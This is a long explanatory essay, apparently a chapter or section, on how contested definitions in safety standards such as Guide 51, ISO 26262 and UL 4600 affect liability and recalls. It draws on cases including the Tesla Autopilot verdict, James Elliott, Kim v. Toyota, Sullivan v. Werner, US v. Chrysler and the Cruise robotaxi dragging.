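# How contested definitions in technical safety standards shape liability and enforcement

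## How a committee's definition comes to have legal effect

Technical safety standards, written by committees of specialists, set out how to make a product or system acceptably safe. Each standard defines its main terms, such as *hazard*, *risk* and *misuse*. The committees cannot make law, but judges, regulators and companies use their definitions, or similar ones, when they decide whether a product was defective and who should pay for an injury.

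In April 2019 George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction into a parked SUV, which hit two people, killing one of them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that Tesla blamed an irresponsible driver's misuse of the system, while the victims' side argued that the system was defective because it invited such inattention. The trial judge upheld the jury's $243 million verdict against Tesla, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in July 2026.

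### Who writes standards, and how

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which handles electrical matters, are federations of national standards bodies. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, also write standards to support particular EU laws when the European Commission requests them. SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, covers vehicles. Autopilot is "Level 2" on its scale of driving automation, which leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. UL, an American organisation, writes standards for electrical goods and, more recently, for autonomous vehicles. SAE and UL have no national delegations. The organisations' procedures differ, but they all fit the six broad stages in AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*.

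At ISO and IEC, a project begins with a proposal. Two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote must support it, and at least four or five of those bodies, depending on the committee's size, must promise to send experts. The experts form a working group and write the draft. Under the joint rulebook, *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), experts appointed by a national body act in a personal capacity and do not represent that body. Most definitions get their wording in working groups, and ISO (2026) announced in a letter to its committees that every project must belong to one from 5 October 2026.

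The draft then goes to the national bodies for eight to sixteen weeks of comment, and the committee's chair judges whether there is consensus. Consensus means that no important part of the "concerned interests" keeps up its opposition on a matter of substance, but it doesn't require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide, case by case, who counts as a concerned interest. Objectors they recognise have a right to a hearing and an appeal, but no veto.

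Two ballots follow, one of twelve weeks on the "enquiry draft" and one of six weeks on the final text. To pass either ballot, a draft needs at least two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Suppose only participating members vote, 16 for and 8 against. The draft just meets the two-thirds rule but fails because a third of all votes are against it. If eight observer members had also voted in favour, only a quarter of the votes would have been against, and it would have passed.

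The count excludes abstentions and any negative vote submitted without technical comments. A national body that objects to a definition because it would shift the cost of accidents onto users must therefore state its objection in technical terms. ISO and IEC also cancel a project that has not reached the final ballot within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. This deadline may give a committee that cannot agree on a contested word some reason to settle for a vague one.

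The definitions in the published standard appear in Clause 3, as the ISO/IEC drafting rules prescribe. Later requirements use the defined terms without explaining them again, so changing a definition alters every requirement that contains the term. If a standard obliges manufacturers to design for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", narrowing the definition of that phrase reduces the range of accidents they must design against, even if the wording of the requirement stays the same.

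### The chain from harm to safety

Many standards take their basic vocabulary from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft standards. Its later definitions depend on the earlier ones. An electric kettle can illustrate them all.

| Term | Meaning in Guide 51 | The kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or to property or the environment | A scalded child |
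| Hazard | "Potential source of harm" | A litre and a half of boiling water |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard | A small child stands within reach of the cord |
| Hazardous event | "Event that can cause harm" | The child pulls the cord and the kettle tips over |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | How many scalds a year, and how bad they are |
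| Tolerable risk | The level of risk that society's current values accept in a given context | The number of scalds that people will put up with |
| Safety | "Freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | A kettle that stays within that number |

ISO/IEC split the probability of harm into three parts: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In an invented example, a million households each boil a kettle 1,000 times a year. A small child is within reach of the cord on one boil in ten, which makes 100 million exposures. The child pulls the kettle over in one exposure in 100,000, or 1,000 times a year. Half the time an adult catches the kettle or the water misses the child, which leaves 500 scalds a year, or one for every 2,000 kettles. If each scald costs $20,000 in treatment and suffering, the yearly risk is $10 million,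 or $10 a kettle.

Suppose the committee decides that, for every million kettles, society tolerates 200 scalds a year that send a child to hospital. A kettle that causes more than that is not safe under the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51. If the maker shortens the cord so that a child can reach it on only one boil in fifty, and the scalds fall to 100, the kettle becomes safe by that definition, although 100 children a year still go to hospital. ISO and IEC recognize that this sounds odd to the public and advise drafters to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

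The maker could have tried other remedies. A locking lid would reduce many of the 500 accidents to a splash without preventing any, which lowers severity but not probability. A warning in the leaflet would cost almost nothing. But ISO/IEC rank safer design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user, and the information may not replace the other two.

The number 200 is the least supported part of this calculation, because ISO/IEC Guide 51 gives neither such a figure nor a formula for finding one. The guide instead lists considerations, including the values of society, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and cost-effectiveness. It also tells committees to revisit the level when technology makes improvements affordable. Two committees could follow this guidance faithfully and set very different levels.

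The definition of risk also leaves room for choice, because "combination" does not specify how to combine probability with severity. A textbook chapter, *Definitions and Terminology*, uses a stricter definition, the expected value of harm, and traces it to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre. By that definition, 500 scalds at $20,000 each and a single $10 million fire are equal risks. A committee that sorts risks into a grid of likelihood against severity might well treat the fire as worse.

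Comparing risks stated in different units can also be misleading. The same chapter puts the chance of dying on German roads at roughly 1 in 15,000 a year, and the chance of dying on a commercial flight at about 1 in 4.5 million per flight, based on an old study of one group of airlines. Which is riskier depends on how often a person flies. On those figures, 300 flights a year would carry the same risk as a year on the road.

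The definition of predictable behaviour matters more than any of these choices. If a committee could treat a child pulling on a cord as something makers need not expect, the analysis would leave out the 500 scalds even though the kettle had not changed. ISO/IEC Guide 51 rules out this exclusion by expressly including the behaviour of children, the elderly and people with disabilities.

### Four routes to a legal consequence

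The most direct route is in the EU, where many product laws state their safety requirements in broad terms and the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards that supply the detail. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets it has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities presume that it satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. How much this leaves the committee to decide depends on who assesses the risk. In some product standards the committee has already assessed the known hazards, and a manufacturer who follows the text does not have to judge how much risk society tolerates. Other standards leave the manufacturer to identify the hazards, and a danger that falls outside the definitions may then go unexamined.

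In a liability suit, a standard usually serves as evidence of what a competent manufacturer would have done. In one case, Tesla relied on SAE guidance under which the driver of a Level 2 car decides which features to use and when. The plaintiffs responded with a 2017 recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. SAE wrote its levels to describe how the driver and the car divide the work of driving, but in court they became part of a dispute over blame, which the judge left to the jury.

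Regulators with recall powers start from the words of a statute. Under US vehicle-safety law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall over a safety-related defect without waiting for a lawsuit, and the statute describes safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents. Carmakers' own standards for electronic systems define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, so a company's engineering file and the agency's order can depend on the same phrase, although the agency decides for itself what is unreasonable. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, also has its own definition of a safe product, which covers reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. National authorities can recall consumer goods that do not meet that definition.

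Contracts and certification can give a definition effect without any public authority. If a retailer writes a standard into a supply agreement, a supplier whose product fails the standard is in breach, even if the product injures nobody. A certification laboratory tests products against the standard's text and licenses its mark to those that pass, and shops, insurers or building inspectors may refuse products without the mark. ISO/IEC ask drafters to consider at the outset whether a new standard will be used for this kind of assessment. This is sensible because certifiers apply definitions almost mechanically, since they have no jury to persuade and it is not their job to ask whether a definition treats users fairly.

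### What an injured person has to prove

Liability suits are more complicated than the other routes because the court applies definitions of its own. A *negligence* claim depends on whether the maker took the care that a reasonable company would have taken. A *strict liability* claim depends on the condition of the product, so a maker who took every precaution can still lose. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida has explained that, under Florida law, a plaintiff claiming strict liability must show that the product was defective or unreasonably dangerous, that the defect existed while the maker had the product, and that it caused the injury. The defect may be in the manufacture of one unit, in the warnings, or in the design of the whole line.

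Florida courts have two tests for a design defect and may apply either or both. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if the product was less safe than ordinary buyers would expect, either in its intended use or in some other use that the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the *risk-utility test*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and leaving out that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

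The kettle with the long cord could pass the consumer-expectations test and fail the risk-utility test. People know that boiling water scalds and that kettles tip, so a jury might find that the kettle behaved as buyers expect. Under risk-utility, the plaintiff would point to the shorter cord. If it added $1 to the cost of each kettle, a million kettles would cost $1 million more to make, and there would be 400 fewer scalds a year, worth $8 million on the figures above. The maker would have to argue that the short cord has a drawback that the calculation leaves out, such as not reaching the socket, which could lead people to use an extension lead.

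Both tests refer to foreseeable use, in wording close to that of Guide 51. Lawyers on either side can use the similarity, but it does not bind a court to the committee's meaning. Courts and committees also agree that some risk will remain. Under Florida law, a manufacturer is not an insurer against every foreseeable accident, and a design need not be the safest possible. But a committee sets the tolerable level of risk in advance for every kettle of a given type, while a jury that has heard from the child's family sets it after the accident, for one kettle.

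Misuse can still limit what a plaintiff recovers after the plaintiff has proved a defect. An injury can have several legal causes, and the defect must be a substantial one but need not be the main one. The jury then divides the fault in percentages, and in most US states a plaintiff who bears the larger share recovers nothing. Drivers have been the ones killed in most fatal Autopilot crashes, but the people who sued Tesla over the Key Largo crash were bystanders or their relatives. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that if the driver had sued and the jury had divided the fault the same way, he would have recovered nothing under most states' rules.

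## What conformity with a standard proves in court

Manufacturers sued over an injury usually want the court to know that their product met the relevant standard. How much this helps depends on the country and the question before the court. In the EU, a harmonised standard is part of the law that determines which products may be sold. In most US states, a standard is evidence, which a jury can follow or disregard. In Pennsylvania, juries generally do not hear about compliance when deciding strict liability claims over a product's design.

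### Standards as part of EU law

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* in 2016. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, on a layer of crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. Cracks in the floors and ceilings then made the building unusable. Elliott paid €1.5 million for repairs and sued Irish Asphalt.

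The Irish High Court found that the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when it meets air and water. Rock taken from the building failed tests against the Irish version of a harmonised standard for aggregates, particularly on sulphur. Irish law implies terms into commercial sales that goods are of "merchantable quality" and fit for their purpose, and the court held that Irish Asphalt had broken both.

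On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU court whether a buyer could prove a breach only with the tests named in the standard, carried out when the rock was supplied. It also asked whether an Irish judge had to presume that rock made to the standard was fit for use.

The Court of Justice first had to decide whether it could interpret the standard, since a private body, CEN, had written it. It held that it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law". The Commission had requested the standard, monitored its drafting and published its reference, and that publication gave conforming products the presumption of conformity. Manufacturers could prove by other means that their products complied with the law, but in the court's view this did not remove the standard's legal effects.

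The court then held that the standard did not control the Irish lawsuit. The directive behind it aimed to remove barriers to trade, so the presumption served only to let conforming products circulate freely. The directive did not harmonise the law of sales or the rules of proof. An Irish judge could therefore rely on tests done years later by other methods, and did not have to presume that conforming rock was fit for its purpose.

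The best objection is that this sends suppliers conflicting signals. The same court had ruled in 2014 that Germany could not impose extra requirements on construction products already covered by harmonised standards. A judge who awards damages over a conforming product in effect imposes an extra requirement too, and suppliers may face a different one in each member state. In *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, Cuccuru therefore examines the judgment separately as public law and as private law.

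The objection has some force for a firm that sells the same rock in a dozen countries. But a damages award doesn't keep the rock off the market. It determines which of two companies pays for a ruined floor, and those companies can bargain over that risk in their contract. If the presumption had applied, a committee working on sulphur tests would in effect have rewritten Irish sales law without being asked to.

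### Who may read the standard

If a standard is part of the law, people arguably should not have to buy it. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org of California and Right to Know of Ireland, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards' owners, including their copyright.

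The organisations won on appeal when the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the refusal in *Public.Resource.Org en Right to Know v Commissie* (2024). According to IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024), the court reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the rule of law, transparency, openness and good governance create an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The court did not abolish copyright in standards, as CEN and CENELEC stressed on the day of the judgment in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024).

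Access to a standard is useful to someone with a claim. Before paying a lawyer, a parent whose child has choked on part of a toy can check how the standard defines a small part and whether it treats the way the child was playing as foreseeable.

The standards bodies' main objection is about money, as the title of Kanevskaia's case note, *Is it really all about the money?*, reflects. National bodies sell standards to fund the system that produces them. If the Commission gives the documents away, somebody else must pay, most likely governments or the companies that already send the most experts to committees. Funding from those companies could make the definitions less balanced, even as free access makes them easier to read.

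After the 2024 judgment, the Commission decided to release international standards as well, and ISO and IEC have gone to court over that decision. In handling one access request, the Commission had the applicant log in to an EU account and retrieve the documents from a web page (European Commission, 2025). *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) sets out the two organisations' case, T-631/24, which asks the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision of 27 September 2024. They argue that the toy judgment covered only harmonised standards, that the Commission never assessed whether the public interest extends to international ones, and that it failed to consult them. They also object that the Commission took their property without fair compensation and offered the texts to anyone in the world, including people to whom EU law does not apply.

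In another case, a Dutch anti-smoking foundation wanted the authorities to enforce EU limits on the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes emit. The tobacco products directive requires those emissions to be measured by ISO methods, which the EU had not published in its Official Journal. In *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in April that such a foundation must have free access to the methods, at the EU's expense. The ruling weakens any claim that the public has a right to read only harmonised standards, but it also supports ISO and IEC's argument that somebody owes them payment. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed it, noting that the court had again declined to rule on whether copyright exists.

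The foundation's real complaint was about the method. A smoker's lips and fingers cover part of the filter, and the Rotterdam District Court had found that the ISO method took too little account of this. But the foundation had been able to read the standards, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026* (2026) records that people who have had such access cannot use the lack of official publication to demand measurement by another method. The Irish judge in the Ballymun case could use other tests because the dispute was about a contract. In the cigarette case the directive prescribed the method, so a committee's account of how a cigarette burns determined whether the product was lawful.

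In October 2026, the Commission proposed putting free access to standards into law, with dedicated repositories for those developed under EU law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to consider the proposal (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026).

### What an American jury may hear

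The main dispute in American courts is whether a jury should hear about a standard at all. Evidence that a manufacturer followed its competitors' practice or a committee's recommendation seems to show only that it was careful, which is not a defence to strict liability.

William Jae Kim was badly injured when he lost control of his Toyota Tundra pickup and went off an embankment. He and his wife argued that the truck was defective because it did not come standard with stability control, a system that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. At trial, Toyota presented evidence that competing pickups did not either, and the jury found for Toyota. Under California's version of the risk-utility test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Evidence about competitors could therefore help Toyota meet that burden.

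Justice Kruger (2018), in *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp*, upheld the verdict and held that the admissibility of industry custom evidence depends on its purpose. According to Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast* (2018), a manufacturer cannot use industry custom to escape liability by showing that it acted reasonably, because a product can have the same safety features as its rivals and still be defective. But custom may be relevant to whether a product is as safe as it should be, given the feasibility and cost of other designs, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Supreme Court allows limited defense use of custom-and-practice evidence* (2018). If no competitor fits a device as standard, for instance, that might be because it makes a truck worse at something buyers need.

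One objection is that jurors may confuse the two uses. Suppose every company sells kettles with long cords. This might show that short cords don't reach the socket, which is relevant to the design, or it might equally show that no company has bothered to shorten them, which is no defence. The evidence looks the same in either case, and the companies whose conduct is in question created it. Stability control is also a reason for caution about custom, since federal regulators required it on all new light vehicles from September 2011.

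California's lower courts had disagreed for decades about whether to admit evidence of industry custom and standards. Midpage's *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2018) lists a 1981 decision against Ford, over the Pinto's fuel tank, that held industry custom inappropriate for weighing risks and benefits. A 2012 decision about a hotel bathtub allowed evidence that a product met industry standards. Wright and Taylor (2018), in *California Supreme Court Says Use of Industry Custom and Practice Evidence Is*, read Kim as letting both plaintiffs and defendants use such evidence. That is a defence-side reading, since Taylor had represented a carmakers' association in the case. Still, a plaintiff whose car lacks a feature that every competitor fits would certainly want the jury to know.

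Pennsylvania's highest court took the opposite course. Michael Sullivan fell through a six-foot mobile scaffold when its platform collapsed. According to Marshall Dennehey's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Rules that Evidence of Product's Compliance with Governmental Regulations*, Sullivan claimed that during normal work a user could accidentally rotate the pins holding the platform in place. The trial judge barred the manufacturer, Werner, from telling the jury that the scaffold complied with industry and government standards, and the jury found the design defective.

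Justice Mundy (2023) wrote the lead opinion in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, which upheld that exclusion. The opinion relied on *Lewis*, a 1987 Pennsylvania decision that had kept industry standards out of strict liability trials because they direct attention to the maker's conduct. Werner argued that *Lewis* no longer made sense after *Tincher*, a 2014 case in which the court had loosened the separation between strict liability and negligence. The lead opinion rejected this argument because *Tincher* "did not overrule Lewis or criticize its reasoning" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2024). Strict liability in Pennsylvania still did not depend on fault, so evidence of the manufacturer's care remained irrelevant.

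Only three of the six justices signed that opinion (Bowman and Brooke, *PA Supreme Court Rejects Industry and Government Standards as Viable Defense*). A separate opinion (Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, 2023) agreed that the trial judge had acted within his discretion but found the record too thin to settle the legal question. A future court with a fuller record might reach a different answer. For now, Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States* counts Pennsylvania as one of only two states that prohibit evidence of conformity with standards in design cases.

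Werner made the strongest case against the rule, as JD Supra's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two* describes. The state's rules of evidence generally favour letting juries hear relevant evidence, and almost every other state admits evidence of conformity. The risk-utility test also asks jurors to compare a design with its alternatives. A committee of specialists may have already made that comparison, using test data that neither side's expert could reproduce, so it is odd to hide its work from the jury.

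Keeping evidence of compliance from a jury is less odd when the specialists who wrote the standard never examined the hazard at issue. If a scaffold standard specifies how much weight a platform must hold, compliance is almost no help in judging whether a worker's boot can turn a pin. Jurors who hear only that the scaffold "met the standard" could easily miss this. A better rule than Pennsylvania's blanket ban would admit evidence of compliance only after the manufacturer shows that the standard addressed the hazard that caused the injury. Judges would then have to read the standard's definitions, which neither a ban nor a general jury instruction requires.

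### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has its own system of liability without fault, and Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 version. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law, and the German government approved a bill to do so in December 2025. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so courts will apply the old rules to older products for years.

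A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, relevant safety requirements, any recall, and the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The directive also treats software as a product.

The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose but aren't binding rules, extend foreseeable use to some misuse. Their examples are a machine operator whose concentration lapses and children behaving as children do. This is close to the approach in Guide 51, and it prevents a maker from excluding such people from the analysis by describing an attentive adult in the manual.

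An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court must presume a defect if the maker failed to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce, or if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. It must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, like a bottle that explodes in someone's hand.

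Suppose a law limited kettle cords to 75 centimetres to keep them away from small children, and a company sold a kettle with a one-metre cord. If a child were scalded, the family could show the breach, and the court would presume a defect. A guest who tripped over the cord could not rely on that presumption, because the rule was not about tripping. If the limit appeared only in a harmonised standard, the family could not rely on the presumption either, because such standards are generally voluntary and the company might have satisfied the law in some other way. The family could still offer the standard as evidence of what people are entitled to expect.

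Compliance creates no matching presumption in the maker's favour, so a kettle that meets every mandatory requirement can still be defective. The maker escapes liability if legal requirements caused the defect, but a company that chose to follow a voluntary standard will struggle to use that defence. Breaking a rule counts against manufacturers automatically, while obeying it only helps them argue their case. They can fairly complain about this imbalance, but it is defensible because safety rules usually set a minimum. Falling below the minimum is strong evidence of danger, while reaching it shows only that the product avoided the dangers the drafters had considered.

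A further presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The injured person then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals mention AI systems here, and under them a claimant would not have to explain how such a system works. Makers can rebut the presumption, and they hold design files and test results that a customer has never seen, though they may argue that it is also hard to prove that a complex product was not defective.

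### A recall that failed over a test procedure

Regulators and injured people have to prove different things, and vague wording can hurt a regulator more. In the 1990s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sought a recall of about 91,000 Chrysler Cirrus and Dodge Stratus cars, contending that their seat belt anchorages violated a federal strength standard. In the test, a laboratory fastens the belts around metal blocks shaped roughly like parts of a body and pulls hard on them.

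Chrysler had run the test with the pelvis-shaped block against the back of the seat. NHTSA's laboratory placed it further forward, and the anchorages failed. Neither the standard nor the agency's published test procedure specified where the block should go.

In *United States v. Chrysler* (1998), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce a recall ordered by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It relied on the doctrine of *fair notice*, which bars the government from penalising a company for breaking a rule if the company could not have worked out the rule's meaning from its text and the agency's public statements. NHTSA's reading of the rule might have been sensible, but a carmaker acting in good faith would not have known that the agency required it. The court considered a recall costly enough to require the same notice as a fine.

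Because of an omission in NHTSA's own drafting, people went on driving cars that had failed the agency's test, and other companies may have learned from the decision to look for similar omissions. NHTSA could instead have tried to prove a safety-related defect without relying on the strength standard. That would have required evidence, unnecessary under a clear test, that the anchorages posed an unreasonable risk on the road.

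A passenger whose belt tore loose in a crash could claim that the anchorage was defective without settling where the block belonged, and could point to a stronger bolt that cost little. The fair notice requirement limits what the government may do to a company for disobeying it, while a strict liability suit compensates someone for harm caused by a product's condition. Federal vehicle-safety law also provides that meeting a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability.

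The ambiguity could still help Chrysler in some suits. A plaintiff whose negligence claim rested solely on a breach of the federal standard would have to prove that breach, and would face the same gap in the standard as NHTSA. Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk, unless the plaintiff shows that the standard was inadequate. A vague test makes that presumption easier to claim. Federal law can also block a suit entirely when regulators deliberately left manufacturers a choice of designs, as the US Supreme Court held in a 2000 case about airbags, but the gap concerning the metal block was an oversight.

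The standard in the Ballymun case was also unclear. It called for a declaration of the aggregate's sulphur content "when required", and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the standard set any sulphur limit that rock had to meet to qualify for the presumption of fitness. The Court of Justice of the European Union never answered that question. It held that the presumption did not apply to a contract dispute, so the supplier could not benefit from the uncertainty.

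## Hazard and harm

A safety analysis starts with a list of hazards, so analysts may never examine a danger that does not meet the definition of *hazard*. Guide 51 defines a hazard as any potential source of harm to people, property or the environment, and ISO's standard for medical devices uses almost the same words. The standards that carmakers follow differ from Guide 51, and from one another, in what counts as harm and what has to cause it.

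### Three definitions

ISO 26262 deals with faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen compare its vocabulary with that of other standards. They summarise its definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behavior", where harm means physical injury or damage to people. Malfunctioning behaviour is a failure, or behaviour that departs from the design intent.

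UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles, defines risk in terms of *loss* instead of harm. A loss is "a substantive adverse outcome", which can be damage to property or the environment, or injury or death of a person or animal. The loss doesn't have to result from a malfunction.

The table applies the three definitions to some invented accidents.

| Accident | Guide 51 | ISO 26262 | UL 4600 |
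|---|---|---|---|
| An electronic brake fault makes a car hit a cyclist | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same fault makes it hit an empty parked van | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| The same fault makes it hit a dog | Covered if the dog counts as property | Not covered | Covered |
| A car works as designed and hits a cyclist | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A car stops as designed and blocks a fire engine, and a house burns down | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

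The broader definitions have gaps too. Guide 51 does not mention animals, and neither it nor UL 4600 clearly covers the time a city loses when robotaxis block its streets. UL 4600 also lets the company that writes the *safety case*, the structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe, decide what "safe" means for that vehicle.

In practice, companies applying ISO 26262 usually assess hazards one at a time and treat the vehicle as safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. Fifty hazards that each injure one person per 100 million miles would together injure one every two million miles, but the standard does not explicitly require companies to add up the risks. UL 4600 strongly recommends doing so.

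The public may not realise that "safe" under ISO 26262 does not cover property damage, so a maker can follow the standard without considering whether a faulty car might wreck a shopfront. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum et al., 2024) points out that some people also consider property damage when they judge whether a risk is reasonable.

### A stopped robotaxi and a fire engine

A driverless car that cannot work out how to proceed may stop in its lane. This reduces the chance of a crash, but the car can obstruct a fire engine. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. According to Koopman and Widen, nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents harmed anyone.

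Under ISO 26262, such a stop is not a hazard if the car did what its designers intended. Under Guide 51 and UL 4600 it can be one, since a delay can lead to a death or the loss of a building, but analysts will find it only if they consider effects beyond the car's own path. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 of these stops a year and they prevent one injury. If one stop in 500 delays an emergency vehicle, and one delay in ten leads to an injury, the stops also cause two injuries a year, which an engineer who counted only collisions would miss.

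California's regulators faced a related problem in 2023, when Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, asked the California Public Utilities Commission for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Cruise could already do so in part of the city at night. The city objected to the expansion. Callers to 911 had reported 92 unplanned stops by autonomous vehicles in the last seven months of 2022, most of them involving Cruise, and one Cruise car had run over a fire hose.

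The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) approved the expansion that August. Commission staff had rejected the city's arguments as grounds for a protest, in part because a protest may not rely purely on policy objections. They assessed the application against the Commission's existing requirements, which included a plan for minimising risks to passengers, a group that does not include people waiting for a fire engine. The Commission acknowledged the emergency services' concerns and left them for later rulemaking.

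Cruise had argued that the technical performance of its cars was a matter for another agency, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). About a week after the approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck and a passenger was hurt. The DMV then asked the company to scale back its operations.

### The Cruise dragging

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked too late, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Koopman (2024) reconstructed this sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

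The car pulled over because Cruise had designed it to do so after some collisions, in order to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The software had misclassified the impact as a blow to the side of the car and failed to detect a person underneath, although a camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The technical report found no hardware or software failure.

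Whether the manoeuvre was a hazard under ISO 26262 depends on the description of the design intent. The car did as intended if Cruise meant it to pull over whenever the software registered a side impact, but it malfunctioned if Cruise meant it never to move with a person underneath. The company describes its own design, so it has considerable control over the answer. A companion standard, ISO 21448, addresses this problem by covering functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or technical limits that can make a system dangerous even when nothing has failed.

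On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial driverless service and for driverless testing. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), which covers the commercial permit, relies on two grounds in the state's regulations. One lets the DMV suspend a permit if it decides, from the vehicles' performance, that they are not safe for the public's operation. The DMV reasoned that pulling over had "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". It therefore did not have to prove a malfunction or establish how much of the woman's injury came from the dragging.

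The other ground was misrepresentation. According to the DMV, Cruise showed its officials a video at a meeting the day after the crash. The video ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. A law firm's report for Cruise attributed the omission partly to internet trouble during the meeting. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites, for the testing permit, a rule about conduct that makes testing an "unreasonable risk to the public" and another that requires immediate suspension when people's safety on the road demands it.

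The California Public Utilities Commission's case against Cruise was entirely about disclosure. The *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) accused the company of withholding a full account for 15 days and then telling the public that it had shared information proactively. Cruise offered to pay $75,000. The Commission asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500 ($7,500 for each of the 15 days), and Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise agreed to the higher sum.

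Cruise also recalled 950 vehicles. In a federal criminal case, it admitted giving NHTSA a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Neither payment depended on whether the pullover was a hazard. The definition of a hazard probably mattered more before the crash, when engineers decided which situations to analyse. Some Cruise staff thought it was unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through a collision like this one.

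### Koopman and Widen's proposal

Koopman and Widen would expand the definition of loss to include damage to the system itself and "negative societal externalities", such as a blocked fire engine. A loss would count no matter who was to blame, so Cruise could not exclude the dragging from the analysis by pointing to the driver who hit the woman first. Their definition of risk would cover patterns of losses as well as single events, and would reflect how much the consequences matter to the people affected.

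They also propose replacing the single test of risk with a set of *safety constraints*, limits a vehicle must meet even if breaking them would reduce total harm. Suppose automation cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 20,000 but doubled pedestrian deaths from 7,000 to 14,000. Risk measured by total deaths would halve, but a constraint on pedestrian deaths could still make the system unacceptable.

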